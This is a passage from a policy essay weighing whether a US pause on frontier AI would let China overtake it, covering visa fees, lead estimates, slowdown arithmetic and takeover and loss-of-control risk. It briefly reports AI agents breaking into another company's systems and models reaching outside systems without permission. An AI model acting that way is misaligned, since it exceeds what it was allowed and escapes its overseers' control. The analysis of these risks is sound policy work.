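| Fees for work after graduation, October 2026 | Charge universities $70,000 for a student's first work permission and $30,000 for an extension | Proposal |

The government has appealed some of these rulings. It intends to collect the fee if the courts allow it, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). The original proclamation did not apply to people already in the country on student visas, who receive many of the new H-1B visas, according to Prothom Alo's *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year*. It therefore threatened established researchers abroad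 more than graduates of American universities.

The last proposal would affect those graduates directly. Optional Practical Training (OPT) lets foreign students work for a year after their degrees, or three years in science and engineering. National Law Review's *DHS Proposes Significant New OPT Fees for F-1 Students* (2026) explains that universities could pass the fees on to students or employers. A well-funded AI company might pay $100,000 to keep a good researcher, but a university laboratory or a small startup often couldn't. Higher Ed Dive's *DHS proposes $70K fee for initial OPT participation and $30K for extensions* reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has said that without the fees, it may shut down OPT.

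International enrolment at US colleges has already fallen, but so far mainly in master's programmes. *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year* (Childs, 2026) reports 18 percent fewer new international students and 22 percent fewer international master's students than a year earlier, but 3 percent more doctoral students. In autumn 2026, a preliminary survey of 809 colleges found another 15 percent drop in new international students. Nearly nine in ten colleges blamed the visa process and 70 percent blamed travel restrictions, according to *International student enrollment fell 2.7% in 2025-26* (Higher Ed Dive). Government visa records for October again showed a rise in doctoral students, of 6 percent, and a fall in master's students, of 15 percent, according to *New international student enrollment in US falls 15% this fall* (Yeni Safak, 2026).

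The doctoral totals are reassuring, but they change slowly. If a doctorate takes five years, a 15 percent drop in one entering class lowers the total by only 3 percent, and a few students delaying graduation over visa worries could hide that. The 15 percent fall in new computer science doctoral students in 2025 may therefore be an earlier warning.

China is trying harder to attract talent. ByteDance, Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou had booths at NeurIPS in San Diego in 2025, and KrASIA describes Chinese companies there looking for graduates who might return to China. In *China to Launch New Type of Visa for Young Science, Technology Professionals* (2025), the government announced the K visa for young scientists and engineers. The visa took effect that October, and applicants don't need an employer to sponsor them, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *China Launches New Visa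 Program to Attract Foreign Talent*.

Foreigners who get a visa may still struggle to find a job. The Straits Times' *China got cool for foreigners. But can they find a job there?* reports that more foreigners want to work in China, but that the economy is slow, youth unemployment is high, and Chinese companies would rather hire foreigners for their overseas branches. China seems much more able to bring back its own graduates than to attract graduates from other countries.

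China also worries about knowledge leaving the country. Rules that took effect in September 2026 allow the authorities to impose travel bans to protect technological security, according to The Daily Jagran's *China Tightens Scrutiny On Business Visas*. If China used these bans widely against AI researchers, some Chinese researchers now in the United States might hesitate to return.

### Would a pause send researchers abroad?

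No country has paused frontier AI development, so nobody has measured how researchers would respond. If only the United States paused, researchers there could still study the safety of existing models, make them cheaper and find new uses for them. Some would be content with that. Others came to the United States to work at the frontier, and they now have an alternative in China. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance told Nikkei Asia, "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too."

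Computing power normally gives researchers a strong reason to stay in the United States, which has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI. But during a pause, nobody could use American data centres to train a more capable model, so even a modest Chinese data centre would be better for that work. The United States would keep its advantage only for work that the pause allowed.

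Pay might keep people from leaving for a while, especially employees with shares in companies about to go public, although a long pause could make those shares worth less. A Chinese student told Global Times that salaries for AI talent in China now match or exceed American ones. One student's opinion in a state newspaper is weak evidence, but pay alone may not keep the people Chinese companies want most.

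Visa rules could cause a country to lose foreign researchers during a pause or help it keep them. A researcher whose right to stay depends on a job might have to leave if their company cut staff. The government could prevent many of these departures by letting laid-off researchers stay, which would cost far less than replacing them.

Ten of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers moved to Chinese institutions in the six years from 2019, or about 1.7 percent a year. If a one-year pause tripled that rate, American institutions would lose roughly an extra 3.5 percent of their top researchers from China. That is 1.3 percent of all their top researchers, if 38 percent come from China. Chinese institutions would gain about 2 percent. If China carried on at full speed, the pause itself would shorten the American lead by a year, so emigration would be a minor part of what the United States lost.

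This calculation treats researchers as interchangeable, but a pause would most frustrate the ambitious ones a rival would most like to hire. Whether they left would also depend on how long they expected the pause to last. Hardly anyone would move a family across the Pacific because of a six-week delay like the one Anthropic announced in November. An indefinite pause would give people much more reason to go, unless China had paused too.

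### Restricting students while rejecting a pause

Four days after declaring that whoever wins AI wins, President Trump extended the $100,000 fee on skilled workers from abroad. Rejecting a pause for fear of China can be consistent with keeping out people American research depends on. The restrictions could help the United States stay ahead if they set China back more than they set back the United States.

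That is the security case for them, and it has some force. The Washington Times (2025) describes a survey of leaders in Chinese AI who trained or worked at American institutions. The head of the state-controlled Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, for example, worked for Microsoft's research arm in Asia and for Facebook. Most such transfers of knowledge are presumably legal, so prosecuting thieves wouldn't stop them. Some students also work on technology with obvious military uses. KrASIA mentions a Chinese student in Florida who researches advanced sensors.

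Matt Sheehan, who led the study of the 100 researchers, replies that nobody knows how many people are spies, but that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research. He argues that the losses from theft could hardly be as large as that contribution. This is probably right about research in general, but a single theft of a frontier model's weights could give China most of the American lead overnight, however much other researchers had contributed.

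The risk of such a theft is a good reason to control access to the weights, but not to keep students out of universities that don't have them. In March 2025, some House Republicans proposed denying all student visas to Chinese nationals. If such a ban had kept out the 100 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, it would have denied American training to the ten who left for China, but the United States would also have gone without the 87 who stayed. Most of the 87 would presumably have worked in China instead.

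Easier visas would not always keep people either. Yang's doctoral adviser, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, called the American immigration process intimidating and uncertain, but he also said that Yang was "quite determined to go back" when a job at Apple was under discussion. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed the current administration's immigration policies after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, but Yang had founded Moonshot in China two years before that administration took office.

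The security case supports careful screening of particular people and projects much better than it supports the new fees, which apply regardless of nationality. DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) lists its aims as combating fraud, strengthening the integrity of the immigration system and protecting American workers. These may be reasonable aims, but they don't help the country stay ahead of China. The recent fall in enrolment has also been much steeper among Indian graduate students (34 percent in 2025–26) than among Chinese ones (5 percent).

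A better defence is that the two policies would take effect at different times. A pause would shrink the United States' lead immediately, while turning away a first-year doctoral student would deprive it of a researcher in about 2031. Someone who expects the contest to be over by then can consistently oppose a pause while accepting the restrictions. But that person can't also cite America's dependence on foreign doctoral students as evidence that a pause now would let China overtake the United States.

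## How long a pause a lead allows

Whether a pause would let China overtake the United States depends on how far ahead American models are, how fast Chinese models improve, and how long the pause lasts. We can measure the lead in months by finding when an American model was first as good as the best Chinese model. If a Chinese model released in December matches an American one released in May, the lead is seven months.

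### Small percentages and long lags

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which can make it look tiny. The *AI Index Report 2026* put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, based on scores from Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two models' answers. Arena's scores work like chess ratings. With scores around 1,500, a 2.7 percent lead is about 40 points, which means voters prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. The 2.7 percent figure means little because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the lead would fall to 1.6 percent without any model changing.

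To convert a gap in scores into months, we need to know how fast the best scores rise. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scores 145.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out two months later, scores 154.0, a lead of 8.7 points, or 6 percent. Epoch AI finds that the best scores have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that lead represents about seven and a half months of progress.

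A single comparison like this is unreliable because the margin of error for Qwen3-Max, from 139.8 to 153.2, covers about eleven months of progress. Averages are more reliable, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum gap of four months and a maximum of 14.

A large gap in scores can also correspond to a short lag. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated a Chinese model released that June. On ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent. Yet GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking overall as Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. American models had improved at hacking so quickly that a few months made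 a large difference. On one mathematics test, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent, but that test can't measure how far apart good models are because they all get nearly full marks.

### Four months or nine

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to end the American lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best American models at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), contradicting estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Xataka's *China ha alcanzado a EEUU en IA de frontera* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute put the gap at a few weeks.

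Kimi K3 fell from third place in July to ninth by mid-September in the ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the latest frontier models. The American lead will usually look shorter than it is just after a major Chinese release, and longer than it is just after a major American one.

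The measured lead also depends on the test. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with published questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Tveit Ihle suspects that Chinese companies tailor their models to the published tests, perhaps unintentionally.

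Bloomberg Intelligence and Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, also published estimates in the autumn. Bloomberg Intelligence's appears in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla found a lag of 4.4 months for open models. Most of the best open models are Chinese.

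| Comparison | Date | American lead in score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | March 2026 | 2.7% | not given |
| US government tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | not given | 8 |
| US government tests, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | not given | 6 |
| Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 17% | 4 |
| Mozilla, best open models | September 2026 | not given | 4.4 |
| LiveBench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 2026 | 3% | not given |
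| Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 38% | up to 9 |

The last two rows are only weeks apart. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, and American companies had just released much better models. The nine-month figure is a loose estimate from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, which also cites Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months for the slightly older GLM-5.3.

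Sources also differ on the trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts US government data from the spring, in which the gap was widening, with data from Artificial Analysis, in which it was steady. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute thought the lag of open models had shrunk from between six and ten months in early 2025 to between four and seven. Seven months seems a fair central estimate of the lead, but four or nine would be easy to defend. These comparisons mostly leave out models that companies have built but not released.

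### What the chips suggest

80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. If a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, as Astral Codex Ten supposes, a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of 14 to 29 months. The measured lead is at most about half that.

Part of the explanation may be that American companies use many of their chips to serve customers rather than to train the next model. Chinese companies are also efficient, and they learn from American ones. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States so closely, which is near the low end of the range estimated from chips.

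China can't easily make up for its lack of chips with other resources. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that most of the power goes to industry and that electricity is no use for AI without advanced chips and memory. Chinese companies have got around the shortage partly by renting chips in other Asian countries. The US government has tightened its rules on such rentals, and Tom's Hardware reports that the developer of GLM has postponed releases as a result. DeepSeek is moving to Chinese-made Huawei chips, which would make it less vulnerable to American rules.

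### The arithmetic of a slowdown

Let *L* be the lead in months, *r* the rival's pace, and *f* the leader's pace after it slows down, with both paces as fractions of the leader's normal pace. The rival then gains *r* − *f* months on the leader every month, so the lead lasts

*L* / (*r* − *f*)

months. Over that time, the leader falls behind its own normal schedule by

*L*(1 − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

months. This is the delay that the lead buys. With a lead of seven months, the results are:

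| Rival's pace | Full pause (*f* = 0) | Half pace (*f* = 0.5) | Three-quarters pace (*f* = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 5 months' delay, lead gone after 5 | 4 months' delay, lead gone after 8 | 3 months' delay, lead gone after 11 |
| 1 | 7 months' delay, lead gone after 7 | 7 months' delay, lead gone after 14 | 7 months' delay, lead gone after 28 |
| 0.8 | 9 months' delay, lead gone after 9 | 12 months' delay, lead gone after 23 | 35 months' delay, lead gone after 140 |
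| 0.5 | 14 months' delay, lead gone after 14 | lead never runs out | lead grows |

If the rival moves at the leader's normal pace, a leader that slows down unilaterally can delay its progress by a total of seven months before the rival catches up. A milder slowdown spreads the same delay over a longer time. If the rival moves slower than the leader's normal pace, a mild slowdown allows more total delay than a full pause, because the lead shrinks so slowly.

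The top row is based on Mozilla's data. The length of task that open models can handle has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed ones, so open models have been improving about 1.4 times as fast. If that continued, they would close the 4.4-month gap in about eleven months without any pause. This projection is doubtful because such trends rest on few models, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and a company that gains ground by imitating the leader will find it harder as the gap narrows.

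A government that wants to keep part of its lead must pause for less time than one willing to use all of it. For example, a government with a seven-month lead that wants to keep four months of it could pause for three months if its rival continued at full pace.

A slowdown would also be harder to control than the formula suggests. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, a government that ordered companies to work at half pace would struggle to tell whether they had obeyed.

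### An extra year or two

Amodei hopes that slowing down could buy "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. The United States can't get that by itself if it has a seven-month lead and its rival continues at full pace. If China moves at 0.8 of the full American pace and the United States slows to half, the United States would use up its whole lead to gain a delay of about twelve months, the bottom of his range.

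The 35 months in the table may look like a way out, but that delay takes almost twelve years to build up. Only the part that comes before the critical level would help. Suppose this level is *D* months away at the leader's normal pace. The rival reaches it after (*D* + *L*)/*r* months, so a leader that wants to arrive no later than its rival can delay by at most

(*D* + *L*)/*r* − *D*

months. If the critical level is a year away, a two-year delay requires one of the following:

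- a lead of 24 months over a rival at full pace
- a lead of about 17 months over a rival at 0.8 of full pace
- a rival at just over half pace, if the lead stays at seven months.

An agreement that slows both countries equally would also work, because the lead would stop shrinking and the delay would last as long as the agreement.

Chip controls could lengthen the lead by slowing the rival, and the crackdown on rented chips suggests controls can have some effect within months. But Amodei expects the measures in the plan to widen the lead over three to five years, and he worries about what AI agents might do within six to twelve months. Most of the extra lead may arrive too late to offset the slowdown.

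### Whether the follower slows down too

The rival's pace may depend on the leader's. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind another and so meets less wind. They can read about American methods and copy training techniques that American companies have already shown to be worth the expense. They can also use distillation, training a model on another model's answers. On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of doing this aggressively and maliciously, The Korea Times reports. Several leading Chinese companies deny it. Analysts think distillation explains only part of Chinese progress, according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

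The history of the lag also suggests that Chinese companies depend on American ones. Since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, the frontier has risen more than twice as fast as non-reasoning models did, yet Chinese companies have not fallen steadily further behind. One would expect this of companies that follow a leader. But it could also be a coincidence, or both countries could have sped up for the same reasons.

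Even a follower that depends heavily on the leader wouldn't slow down at once. If American companies stopped today, Chinese companies could go on learning from everything already released, so they might close most of the gap at nearly their usual pace. They would run out of American work to learn from only as they caught up. Their dependence would therefore hinder them much more in overtaking the United States than in catching up.

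How the leader slows down matters too. In one of two ways ChinaTalk considers, American companies keep building at full speed but hold each model back for longer before release. If they waited an extra six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less material to learn from, and ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold or even grow. But the public gap would shrink, because new Chinese models would compete with American ones six months older than usual. A seven-month lead would look like one month. American politicians who panicked over Kimi K3 might not tolerate that for long, even if the true gap hadn't changed.

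The other way is to restrict what companies build with, such as computing power. ChinaTalk thinks this would take away a chunk of the United States' lead but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. Astral Codex Ten estimates that halving American computing power would cause a one-time setback of four to seven months. Seven months would be the whole lead, so ChinaTalk's conclusion depends on Chinese companies slowing down somewhat as well.

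The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei also wants limits on unauthorised distillation. Such limits could lengthen the lead. But if they worked, Chinese companies would depend less on American models, so they would slow down less when the United States did. People who favour a slowdown therefore can't count the full benefit of both the longer lead and the Chinese slowdown.

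### Uneven leads and stolen models

The size of the lead varies widely by skill. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall but only four months behind in hacking. A government that mainly fears Chinese cyberattacks should therefore base its pause on the four-month estimate, which would make the pause shorter. In a private test of translating software into other programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80.1 percent. Someone who thinks software skill will decide who automates AI research first might conclude that the important lead is larger than the overall estimate.

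Theft could wipe out the lead whatever the formula predicts. A pause makes theft more damaging, because a stolen model stays at the frontier until the leader resumes. Without a pause, the leader could pull ahead again if the thief couldn't keep up without stealing more. But a pausing company can also move engineers from training to security. Whether a pause raises the overall risk probably depends on whether companies do that.

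### Self-improvement and the jump after a pause

AI that speeds up AI research could change the size of a lead. Suppose it doubles the pace of American companies while the pace of Chinese companies stays the same. The United States then gains a month on China every month, so after six months without a pause, a seven-month lead becomes a 13-month one, measured by how long China would need to catch up. This is an argument for pausing later, when the lead would allow a longer pause.

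But in those six months American models would make as much progress as they used to make in a year, and Amodei fears that safety work can't keep up with that pace. Chinese developers have also said that their models are speeding up their research, according to The Decoder. Still, the country with far more chips can run far more AI researchers, so the lead may well widen. The speed limits on recursive self-improvement that Amodei proposed in November would deliberately give up some of that added lead.

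A pause may also end with a jump in AI capabilities. Companies would presumably keep buying chips during the pause and could use all of them once it ended. Suppose the computing power available for training triples every year. By Astral Codex Ten's conversion, a threefold increase equals six to eleven months of progress, so a company's first new model after a one-year pause might recover half or more of the lost year. The jump would be larger if researchers had also kept improving their methods in small experiments.

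This makes a pause less damaging to the United States in its rivalry with China. Suppose the United States starts seven months ahead and pauses for a year while China continues at full pace. China ends up five months ahead, but a jump of six to eleven months would put the United States back in front once it had trained the new model. China's lead would be temporary, unless China had used it to do something irreversible.

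The jump is a serious drawback for safety. Researchers would have spent the year studying the old models, and would then face a much more capable one without having seen anything in between. A slowdown avoids most of this because models keep improving in small steps. A pause could avoid it too if the government let companies increase the size of their training runs only gradually afterwards, though by then the companies would have many idle chips and a rival close behind or ahead.

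## Whether being overtaken is more dangerous than going on

Premise 4 compares two dangers. If the United States pauses, China might overtake it and then misuse or lose control of the more powerful AI. If the United States goes on, it might lose control of its own AI or provoke a war. People who oppose a pause usually describe the danger of being overtaken in detail and say much less about the danger of going on.

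### What a rival could do with a lead

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei compares powerful AI running in a data centre to a new country that appears in about 2027. Its 50 million people are all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and think ten times as fast as people elsewhere. One of his worries is that a dictator might build and control such a "country" and use it to dominate the world.

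Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) applies this worry to China. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and those people can refuse or rebel. AI could do this work instead, which might make such a government very hard to remove. Anthropic also expects AI to shape the military balance, and says the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

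*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that repression mostly harms people in China, as Amodei concedes, and that other countries should ask whether China is aggressive, not whether it is autocratic. This distinction is useful, but the worry remains, because Anthropic also accuses China of hacking foreign governments and selling surveillance technology to other autocrats, and a government that no longer feared any rival might become more aggressive.

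### From a better model to domination

A lead in AI would let China dominate other countries only if the lead gave it a decisive advantage, China could quickly turn its models into usable power, and the United States couldn't catch up in time. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated".

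A decisive advantage is one large enough to overpower every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence could provide one only under two conditions. AI's military value would have to jump suddenly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or attack the project before it succeeded. The AI would also have to prevent nuclear retaliation, for instance by finding a rival's submarines and missile launchers or shooting down all its missiles. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

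Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a slight lead would let one country overpower another. If AI progress consists of many small steps, a country at step 30 might overpower one at step 15 but not one at step 29. A country that did get far ahead could lose its lead to theft, sabotage or missile strikes on its data centres. They put AI companies in 2025 at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level reliably keeps out a determined state. Recursive self-improvement might still produce a huge lead, but they argue that it would also make loss of control more likely, and that a country that has lost control of its AI has no advantage.

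How quickly a government can turn a model into power depends on the kind of power. Anthropic thinks a government could put new capabilities to military use "in weeks, not years". This is convincing for hacking, because the model can do most of the hacking itself. Anthropic reports that the makers of Firefox, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, China could have exploited flaws like these before anyone fixed them.

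Drones and ships take longer because they have to be built. Prasad and Welch's example of the Second World War also shows the limits of a technical lead, since Germany and Japan began with better technology in some areas and still lost to larger economies. If industrial capacity still decides long wars, a few months' lead in AI models matters less than China's factories, which an American pause on frontier models would hardly affect.

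A country that fell behind could probably also catch up. Anthropic warns that calling the competition a race can wrongly suggest a finish line, although its paper presents the next two years as the time to secure a lead. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* calls the assumption that only those two years will decide the contest unfounded. The United States has far more chips than China, so it could probably regain a lead it lost during a short pause. The main danger of a brief Chinese lead would then be what China did with it, such as attacking computer networks or moving against Taiwan.

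### The dangers of going on

Katzke and Futerman grant, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its builder a decisive advantage, but argue that this makes racing towards it extremely dangerous. If China believed an American project would soon leave it defenceless, it would have a reason to strike the project first, perhaps with a cyberattack or conventional missiles.

The United States could avoid such an attack if China didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then China wouldn't be racing to build it. Secrecy might also work, but a project of that size would be very hard to hide. China might also hold back if it expected to win, but the race would then be too close for the US to spare time for safety. If China can steal the American work, the US gains little by racing, and if it can't, China has more reason to attack.

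Under the same assumption, losing control would be both more harmful and more likely. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. And if its abilities had jumped suddenly, engineers would have had little time to develop new ways of controlling it. Even if they succeeded, the few people in command of the system would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make it much easier for them to stage a coup and end the democracy the race was meant to defend.

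This is a strong argument against racing to superintelligence, but a weaker one for pausing alone. If the United States stopped and China went on, the dangers of war and loss of control would remain, and American leaders would be the ones deciding whether to attack a rival's data centres. Katzke and Futerman themselves conclude that both countries should hold back. Their argument doesn't apply to someone who only wants the US to keep a modest general lead, but that person can't also claim that a modest Chinese lead would give China command of the world.

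Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a race would lead to an attack. Political leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither country would lightly strike a nuclear power. They think an attack would become more likely if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. The "triple risk" in their title is that a country that races might lose, cause a war or lose control of its AI. People easily forget the risk of losing because they compare pausing with winning, although racing makes winning more likely but not certain.

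Building a controllable AI wouldn't end the danger either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five possible catastrophes, and making AI follow its developers' intentions would by itself prevent only one of them, a takeover by misaligned AI. It wouldn't stop a small group from misusing obedient AI, a rival from starting a preventive war, repeated disruptions from causing society to collapse, or people from gradually handing power to machines because their competitors were doing so. Laws and institutions have to deal with much of this, and they change slowly no matter how fast AI improves.

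They conclude that racing is in no country's interest. In their payoff tables, however, a country does worst if it alone holds back, and they take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race.

### Where the choice flips

A thought experiment can show how bad coming second would have to be to justify continuing to build. Suppose that losing control of a superintelligence does 1 unit of harm, whoever built it, and that living under a superintelligence controlled by China does *h* units. In Katzke and Futerman's earlier example, *h* is 1, because Chinese control is treated as equally bad as a loss of control. If the US builds, the expected harm is 0.1 units, because it has a 10 percent risk of losing control. If it holds back, the expected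 harm is 0.2 units, because there is a 20 percent chance that China builds instead, so the US builds.

If China also has a 10 percent chance of losing control, the expected harm from holding back is 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9*h*). The two options are equally harmful at *h* = 0.44, so someone who thinks Chinese domination would be less than 44 percent as bad as losing control should want the US to hold back.

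But a country that pauses can resume later, when it may know better how to control its AI. Suppose that:

- China has a 10 percent chance of finishing first if the US goes on, and a higher chance *b* if the US pauses
- each country has a chance *p* of losing control if it builds superintelligence
- a pause halves *p* for the US but not for China.

The expected harm of going on is

0.9*p* + 0.1 × [*p* + (1 − *p*)*h*]

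and the expected harm of pausing is

(1 − *b*) × *p*/2 + *b* × [*p* + (1 − *p*)*h*].

Pausing is better if coming second is less bad, as a percentage of the harm of losing control, than the figure in this table.

| Chance of losing control (*p*) | Pause raises China's chance of finishing first to 20% | To 30% | To 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| 5% | 21% | 9% | 3% |
| 10% | 44% | 19% | 7% |
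| 20% | 100% | 44% | 16% |

Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 10 percent, and thinks Chinese domination would be 30 percent as bad as that, should accept a pause that raises China's chance of finishing first to 20 percent but reject one that raises it to 30 percent. People with the same values and fears can therefore disagree about a pause simply because they estimate the American lead differently. If the lead is long enough that a short pause doesn't help China finish first, pausing is better no matter how bad coming second would be.

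The case for a pause also depends on how much it reduces the American risk. If it reduced that risk by a quarter instead of a half, the 44 percent in the bottom row would fall to 22 percent.

The value of *h* depends partly on whether a lead would be decisive. If there is a one in five chance that it would be, and domination would be half as bad as losing control, *h* is about 10 percent, plus something for the lesser harms of a temporary Chinese lead. Doubts that AI could overpower a nuclear state make a decisive lead seem less likely. They also reduce the damage we should expect from an uncontrolled AI, but probably by less. Nuclear weapons deter governments, which have cities to lose, but might not deter an AI with copies of itself on computers around the world.

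The value of *h* also depends on what people fear most. Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb, thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials who think in terms of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. For Compton *h* is far below 1, and for those officials it is at least 1. Extinction is permanent, while dictatorships have so far always ended. But if AI let a government do without human enforcers, its rule might last much longer than any dictatorship has.

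This calculation also treats an American superintelligence as harmless if the US keeps control of it. Anyone who fears that it would lead to a coup should count only how much worse Chinese control would be than American control.

### Whether it matters who loses control

If nobody can control a superintelligence, it doesn't matter who builds it first, and only delay helps. A country seven months ahead could delay the disaster by about seven months by pausing alone, or by longer if its rival also slowed down. If both countries are certain to keep control, the only danger left to weigh is being overtaken, and the US should go on.

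Between these extremes, the answer depends a great deal on which country is more careful. Suppose the US has a 10 percent chance of losing control, and a pause would halve that but raise China's chance of finishing first from 10 to 30 percent.

| China's chance of losing control | Pausing is better if coming second is less bad than |
|---|---|
| 5% | 24% of losing control |
| 10% | 19% |
| 20% | 9% |
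| 30% | never better |

If China were three times as likely as the US to lose control of its AI, the US should keep developing AI even if it saw no harm in Chinese rule, because the US would be the safer developer.

Anthropic presents evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. By its account, only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published tests of whether their models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. In an independent assessment published in April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also refused far fewer requests about CBRN weapons than American frontier models did.

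Anthropic competes with these companies and was arguing for tighter chip controls, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. It is mostly a gap in preventing misuse, though, and whether a model refuses to help a terrorist may not predict whether it will try to escape its developers' control. A company can also run safety tests without publishing the results. A company seven months behind has less reason to worry about losing control, because others have already built models as capable as its own, so it may behave differently at the frontier.

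American companies' record on control is not reassuring. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and Anthropic's models reached outside systems without permission. But American companies have the most capable models, so we would expect them to have such accidents first, and both companies disclosed theirs. Chinese companies might have had similar accidents and not disclosed them. The evidence therefore supports a difference in safeguards against misuse, but it isn't enough to determine whether China's chance of losing control is 10 percent or 30 percent.

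Open models make carelessness more dangerous, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Chinese companies have released more of their best models openly than American companies have, though Anthropic says the Chinese companies are beginning to keep their best models to themselves.

Governments matter as well as companies. China requires security assessments before a public release, while Trump calls the danger of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Rendall and colleagues add that the American government's job cuts in early 2025 affected most federal employees working on AI, including AI safety.

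The US could also help China be more careful. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country gains if its rival loses control, so each has a reason to share ways of preventing it. During the Cold War, the US gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If American researchers used a pause to find better ways of controlling AI and published them, the pause would make both countries safer.

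### Spending the lead on safety

Some people who want to race agree that losing control of AI is a serious danger, but see that as a reason to get further ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it for extra safety work when the danger was greatest, and then negotiate safety rules with China from a position of strength. Anthropic also wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, and warns that a close race would tempt companies to skip safety measures and governments to avoid regulating.

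This is a good reason to prefer a large lead to a small one. But Katzke and Futerman's argument about war applies to a large lead, since the further behind China falls, the more reason it has to attack.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States would use its lead to improve safety, because the Trump administration has shown so little concern about it. Companies have been somewhat more willing to slow down. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed training a model by at least six weeks. Neither gave up much of the lead, but both acted without being sure that Chinese companies would do the same. Anyone who wants a lead so that they can use it for safety accepts that slowing down can be safe, and disagrees only about when to do it.

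Racers also reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slower progress would slow their work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next one. Racing also makes safety tests less useful, because a developer that can't risk stopping gains little from learning that a model is dangerous.

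### How likely loss of control is

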